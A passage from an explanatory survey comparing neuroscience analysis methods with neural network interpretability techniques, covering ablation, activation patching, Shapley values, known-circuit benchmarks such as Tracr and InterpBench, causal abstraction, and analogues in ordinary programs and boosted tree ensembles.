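### Counterparts in network interpretability

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) points out that early circuit research on image classifiers used many ideas from visual neuroscience. Most of the methods tested on the chip have fairly close counterparts for neural networks.

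| Method used on the chip | Counterpart for networks | Where the counterpart is stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their wiring | Reading circuits from weights | Researchers first work out what the connected neurons respond to, as with curve detectors |
| Lesions | Ablation | Inputs can isolate one task, and patching can replace information as well as destroy it |
| Tuning curves | Strongest dataset examples, linear probes | Artificial inputs and interventions can test the proposed meaning |
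| Correlations between transistors | Neuron correlations, CKA | Shuffled inputs and retrained networks provide baselines |
| Local field potentials | Averages over a layer, loosely | No clear advantage |
| Granger causality | Activation patching, path patching | Researchers change the suspected cause and measure the effect |
| Non-negative matrix factorization | Sparse autoencoders | Much larger dictionaries, and features that researchers can edit |

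Good access to the system doesn't explain these advantages. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists reasons why artificial networks are easier to study than brains, including complete recordings, known connection strengths, easy interventions and the chance for everyone to study the same network. All four also apply to the simulated chip, but they weren't enough for neuroscience methods to explain how it works.

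Control over the task makes more of a difference. Jonas and Kording write that lesions would have been more informative if the processor had been repeating one mathematical operation. Language model researchers can come close to this. For example, Zeng and colleagues could use dictionary prompts that differed only in the key to look up, so a patch between two prompts replaced little besides information about the key.

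Using patching instead of Granger causality is the clearest improvement. To test whether the accumulator influences the registers, one could replace the accumulator's value mid-run and see whether the registers change. The simulator allowed this kind of experiment, but Jonas and Kording were testing methods that neuroscientists commonly use on recordings.

An intervention can show that a component affects a behaviour without explaining how. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) argues that many interpretability studies find such a component and treat it as the mechanism, without working out what it does. It cites a study in which locating factual information in a GPT model's middle layers did not reliably show where to edit the facts. The Donkey Kong transistor is an extreme case, because the experiment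 correctly shows that the game needs the transistor but does not show that the transistor is part of an adder.

### Is a processor too unlike a brain?

Jonas and Kording accept that processors and brains differ in many ways, such as that brains are noisy and a typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor. But they see little reason to expect their methods to work better on a brain, which is far more complicated.

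*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, argues that engineers deliberately keep the levels of a computer separate, so that the same game can run on different hardware and transistor designers needn't think about games. There is therefore no reason for a transistor's activity to correspond to anything in a game. Learning, however, adjusts a brain or a neural network gradually, according to how well the whole system performs, which may tie its parts more closely to the outside world. This would explain why researchers find neurons for faces in brains and for curves in image classifiers.

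The argument is plausible, but finding interpretable parts is weaker evidence than it seems, because autoencoders also find interpretable features in transformers with random weights. The essay concludes that researchers can find and steer meaningful variables in both brains and language models, but can't yet explain either as completely as they can explain an engine.

A comparison by Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, suggests a more specific objection:

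| Computer | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Program code | Parameters |
| Processor | Architecture |
| Memory | Activations |
| Variable | Neuron or feature direction |

In these terms, Jonas and Kording lesioned the counterpart of the architecture and left intact the game's code, the counterpart of the parameters. Ablating a neuron is more like overwriting one of the game's variables. If that variable holds the player's position, a researcher would learn something about the game from the damage.

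The distinction is less clear for language models, because their prompts work partly like programs and the same parameters serve many tasks. Removing the first three recurrent layers of Qwen3.5-9B ruined both dictionary lookup and ordinary text prediction. A researcher who tested only dictionary prompts could have mistakenly called these the "lookup layers", just as one could mistakenly label some transistors "Donkey Kong transistors".

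### Were the tasks and experiments too crude?

A video game uses many of the chip's functions at once, so it is a poor task for isolating any of them. Jonas and Kording agree but reply that neuroscientists have the same problem, since even simple animal behaviours involve attention, memory and several senses.

In *PLOS Science Wednesday* (2017), an online question session with both researchers, a reader objected that animals have a wider range of behaviours to compare. For example, a lesion might impair reaching for an object but not grasping it. Jonas answered that a processor can in principle run any program, though this small chip had only a limited set of behaviours. He thought a bigger problem with lesions in animals is that brains, unlike the chip, can reorganize and recover functions after damage.

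*Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017) uses the chip study to question whether researchers can infer the processes behind behaviour by examining the hardware. A researcher who first worked out that the chip's games involve addition would at least know to look for an adder. Jonas and Kording also say better theories would have helped in this way.

Another objection, reported by Jonas, is that the paper simply showed its authors to be bad experimentalists. Benster's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* describes a better approach, in which an experimenter varies the voltages on a single transistor until its function is clear, then does the same for small groups of transistors to identify the logic gates, and then for larger circuits such as adders.

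This would work well on modules whose boundaries are known. An adder for two one-byte numbers and a carry digit has 17 binary inputs, so a simulation could test all $2^{17}$ = 131,072 combinations. But 3,510 transistors have $2^{3510}$ on/off combinations, so the experimenter has to divide the chip into modules first. Benster acknowledges that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or even whether it has a comparable hierarchy. Researchers who study neural networks have a similar problem, because layers and attention heads aren't necessarily the units of computation.

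Lesioning several parts at once can reveal contributions that single lesions miss because other parts compensate. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, lesioned every node and connection of a small network that played an arcade game, both singly and in combination. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* gives the example of an orchestra, where removing one violinist makes little difference because the others cover the part, but removing the whole string section ruins the performance.

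The Shapley value accounts for this by averaging a part's contribution over all the groups it could join:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ parts, and $v(S)$ is the system's performance with only the parts in $S$ working. Suppose either of two attention heads is enough to give the right answer. Ablating just one changes nothing, so single lesions score both heads 0. But each head contributes 1 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5.

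An exact calculation requires testing every possible combination of parts, which is impossible for large systems, so researchers have to estimate the result from a sample. Even an exact calculation wouldn't correct the mistake about Donkey Kong. Damaging the transistor really does stop the game, so the transistor would still get credit for the game.

### Lindsay's proposal

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, agrees that neuroscientists should test their tools but prefers neural networks to a microprocessor as the test system. Artificial neurons add up weighted inputs and apply a nonlinear function, much like many neuroscientists' models of real neurons, so they satisfy the assumptions of more tools. Some tools still don't fit, because most artificial networks have no oscillations or local field potentials, and they respond identically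 each time to the same input, so there is no noise to analyse.

Jonas and Kording valued the chip because they knew how it works. Lindsay sees an advantage in not knowing, because researchers who know the answer may steer a method towards it. To judge success without an answer key, Lindsay proposes four grades:

- The method returns nothing, or nothing anyone can interpret.
- The results suggest an interpretation that is too vague to test.
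- The results lead to a specific new experiment.
- The experiment confirms the interpretation.

In Lindsay's example, a network classifies handwritten digits in noisy images. The method being tested, demixed principal component analysis, looks for separate directions in the activations for different properties of the input. It fails if every direction mixes digit and noise. If it separates them, the researcher can remove the noise directions from the activations. The method gets the highest grade for that network if this improves accuracy.

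Lindsay wants researchers to repeat this for many tools and many kinds of network, choose the combinations in advance, and publish every result, including failures. A table of the results, with tools as rows and networks as columns, would also show directly how portable each tool is.

Even the highest grade is weaker than a match with a known answer, because a confirmed prediction may fit more than one explanation, as in the dispute over card-shuffling networks.

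Earlier studies of artificial networks had cast doubt on some popular tools. According to Lindsay, several studies found that neurons' selectivity for one kind of stimulus, which neuroscientists have long valued, matters much less for a network's performance than expected and can even accompany worse performance. Another study found that similarity measures for recurrent networks partly reflect details unrelated to what the networks do, while an analysis of their dynamics gave more consistent results.

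Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested the tools used to decide which artificial network best resembles a brain. They replaced the brain recordings with activations from networks of known architecture, then checked whether the tools picked the right architecture. The tools, including CKA, had mixed success, and the results depended heavily on the images used.

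### Transformers with known circuits

Researchers can also build a neural network around a known algorithm. Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, converts short programs into the weights of a transformer. One example program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the sequence "x a x b", the correct outputs are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. The transformer can compute this by using an MLP to mark each "x" with 1 and every other token with 0, then an attention head to average the marks over all positions so far. At the third token, the average of 1, 0 and 1 is 2/3.

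A circuit-finding method that works should return exactly these parts. But Tracr's transformers are unrealistic because most of their weights and activations are zero and they have no superposition. A method could do well on them and fail on a trained network, or the reverse.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, therefore trained more realistic transformers to follow known circuits. Their collection has 86 models, 85 of them based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified circuit for the indirect-object task. Training uses the same kind of swap as activation patching. Let $\mathcal{M}[V \leftarrow s](b)$ be the output of model $\mathcal{M}$ on input $b$ when part $V$ has the value it would have on input $s$. The first loss is

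$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{swap}} = \sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\Big(\mathcal{H}[V \leftarrow s](b),\; \mathcal{N}[\Pi(V) \leftarrow s](b)\Big)$$

$\mathcal{H}$ is the model with the known algorithm, $\mathcal{N}$ is the network being trained, and $\Pi(V)$ is the part of the network that the researchers assigned to $V$.

For example, $V$ might store whether the subject is singular or plural, and the researchers might assign it to attention head 3. If $b$ is "The apple in the box" and $s$ is "The apples in the box", replacing the value of $V$ for $b$ with its value for $s$ changes the algorithm's output from "is" to "are". The loss trains the network to make the same change when the researchers replace head 3's output on $b$ with its output on $s$.

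This doesn't stop head 5 from also influencing the verb. A method that included head 5 in the circuit would then be right, but the answer key would count it as wrong. A second loss therefore requires that swapping any unassigned part $U$ leave the correct answer $y_b$ unchanged:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\Big(y_b,\; \mathcal{N}[U \leftarrow s](b)\Big)$$

Without the second loss, parts outside the intended circuit affected the output. The 16 main models, trained with both losses, passed every swap test on held-out data, and their weight distributions were much closer to those of normally trained transformers than Tracr's were.

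Gupta and colleagues used the 16 models to compare five automatic methods for finding circuits. They scored each method by how well it separated connections in the circuit from those outside it.

| Method | How it judges a connection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Replaces activations and measures the effect | Among the best |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | Averages gradient estimates from several points | Statistically tied with ACDC |
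| Subnetwork probing on connections | Learns which connections to keep | Worse than ACDC, but tied with integrated gradients |
| Subnetwork probing on components | Learns which components to keep | Clearly worse than ACDC |
| Edge attribution patching | Uses one gradient estimate | Poor |

ACDC and subnetwork probing looked about equally good in an earlier comparison that relied mainly on circuits people had found by hand. On the models with known circuits, however, a randomly chosen ACDC score beats a randomly chosen score from subnetwork probing on components about 74% of the time. Relying on circuits found by hand may have hidden the difference, since nobody can be sure they are correct or complete.

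The poor result for edge attribution patching agrees with McCann's finding that gradient estimates can be badly wrong. But some of the failure may come from the benchmark. Gupta and colleagues noticed that their models had very small gradients, possibly because training continued until the models passed every test. This would handicap methods that rely on gradients, possibly more than in an ordinary transformer.

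The answer key may also be flawed. Only components in the intended circuit mattered when Gupta and colleagues replaced components with their average values, but some others also mattered when they used zeros instead. Either the circuits aren't entirely correct or, as many researchers believe, zeros disrupt a network in misleading ways.

The models are small, and each performs a single task. Gupta and colleagues left out sparse autoencoders because models this small have too few features for a meaningful test. All 86 models are also transformers, so a method's score on them is weak evidence of how it would do on Mamba. Tracr produces only transformers, but the two training losses require only that researchers can swap the values of a model's parts, so the same approach could in principle give a recurrent network a known circuit.

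### Ordinary programs

A program has no learned activations, but researchers can do the equivalent of activation patching by changing its variables. Suppose a program chooses the verb for "The apples in the box" by storing "plural" in a variable and reading it later. A programmer can pause the program, change the variable to "singular" and let the program continue. If it then prints "is", the variable controls the verb.

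Causal abstraction also applies to systems that are not neural networks. An explanation is a causal abstraction of a system if changing a variable in the explanation always has the same effect as changing the matching part of the system. On the MOS 6502, the explanation might be that a certain circuit adds two numbers. To test it, one could force the circuit's output wires to 13 and check that the chip continues exactly as if the sum had been 13. The test doesn't depend on whether the matching parts are wires, program variables or attention heads.

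*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (Gurushankar and Grover, 2021) defines understanding in terms of interventions. Understanding a system requires a short description of it that identifies the smallest set of changes needed to produce a desired behaviour. The definition covers any network of connected nodes that each compute a function, whether the nodes are neurons or logic gates. The description has to be short so that a complete simulation doesn't count. Jonas and Kording had a perfect simulation of the chip, but it didn't give them such a description.

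Gurushankar and Grover prove that no algorithm can do this for every system. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide non-trivial questions about what an arbitrary program computes. This rules out a perfectly portable, fully automatic method under their definition. A method could still succeed on particular systems, and they work through several small examples.

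Methods that treat features as directions are much less suited to programs, because averaging the values a program stores can give meaningless results. Computers commonly store the letter "a" as 97, "b" as 98 and "c" as 99, so the average of "a" and "c" is "b", but this reflects only the numbering. A steering vector made by averaging memory addresses could point to unrelated data. Someone could still train a linear probe or a sparse autoencoder on a program's memory, but they would have no reason to expect its directions to mean anything.

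Reverse-engineering a program also involves a search for meaningful units. Olah notes that one has to divide the program's memory into variables and work out what each one represents. This is often manageable because processors handle whole bytes efficiently, so a byte usually holds one thing. A privileged basis has a similar effect on neurons, and a polysemantic neuron is like a byte that stores several unrelated things.

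Input attribution estimates how much each part of the input contributed to an output. It can work without looking inside the system, by changing part of the input and rerunning the program. But the results can mislead. For example, if a password has two wrong characters, correcting only one still leaves access denied, so testing one character at a time would suggest that neither matters.

### Tree ensembles

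A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree that predicts rain might check whether humidity is above 80% and, if so, whether air pressure is below 1,000 hectopascals. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls a model simulatable if a person can inspect all of it and calculate its output by hand, and limits the depth of decision trees to keep them simulatable.

Practical systems often use an ensemble, which combines the outputs of many trees. In a boosted ensemble, each new tree learns to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and the final score is

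$$F_M(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} T_m(x)$$

A decision tree that is three questions deep has up to eight endpoints, which a person can read. An ensemble of 500 trees, each six questions deep, has up to 32,000. Anyone can still check a single prediction by following 500 short paths, one per tree, but nobody can take in the whole model.

The sum of the trees' outputs resembles a residual stream, because each tree adds to a running total. The total after the first 100 trees is a meaningful early prediction, similar to what the logit lens tries to get from a transformer. But each tree takes only the original input, while a transformer's later layers also use the outputs of earlier layers.

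Patching is therefore possible but not very informative. Suppose three trees output 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2, for a total of 0.4. Replacing the second output with 0.4 raises the total by 0.5, the difference between the old and new outputs. Nothing else changes, because no other tree uses that output. There are no circuits between trees, so interventions are more useful inside a tree, where forcing the answer to one question changes which questions come next.

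Attribution patching and feature visualization need gradients, so neither can work on a decision tree without changes. A tree's output stays constant until an input crosses a threshold, then jumps. If a weather-forecasting tree splits at 80% humidity, the gradient at 79% is zero, although a rise to 81% could change the forecast.

Methods that perturb the input avoid this problem. SHAP, for example, uses Shapley values with the inputs as the parts. Suppose the rain tree outputs 1 only when the air is humid and the pressure is low, and the comparison is a dry day with high pressure. Changing either input alone leaves the output at 0, while changing both raises it to 1. Whichever input changes second gets the credit, so averaging over the two orders gives each input 0.5.

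The attributions depend on the comparison day. If that day had already been humid, the entire attribution would have gone to pressure. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) warns that perturbation methods such as SHAP can give unfaithful explanations of neural networks when the data differ from the training data, and that small adversarial changes can make these methods give misleading results.

The table compares what the main methods can act on in programs and boosted trees.

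| Method | Ordinary program | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change a variable during a run | Force the answer to a question, or replace a tree's output |
| Causal abstraction | Match the explanation to variables | Match the explanation to questions or groups of trees |
| Input attribution by perturbation | Possible | Possible |
| Gradient-based attribution | Usually nothing, because of branches and discrete values | Zero almost everywhere |
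| Logit lens | No general counterpart | The total after some of the trees |
| Linear probes and sparse autoencoders | Memory values, whose directions usually mean nothing | No activation vectors, unless researchers construct them from the paths taken |
| Attention-head analysis | Nothing | Nothing |
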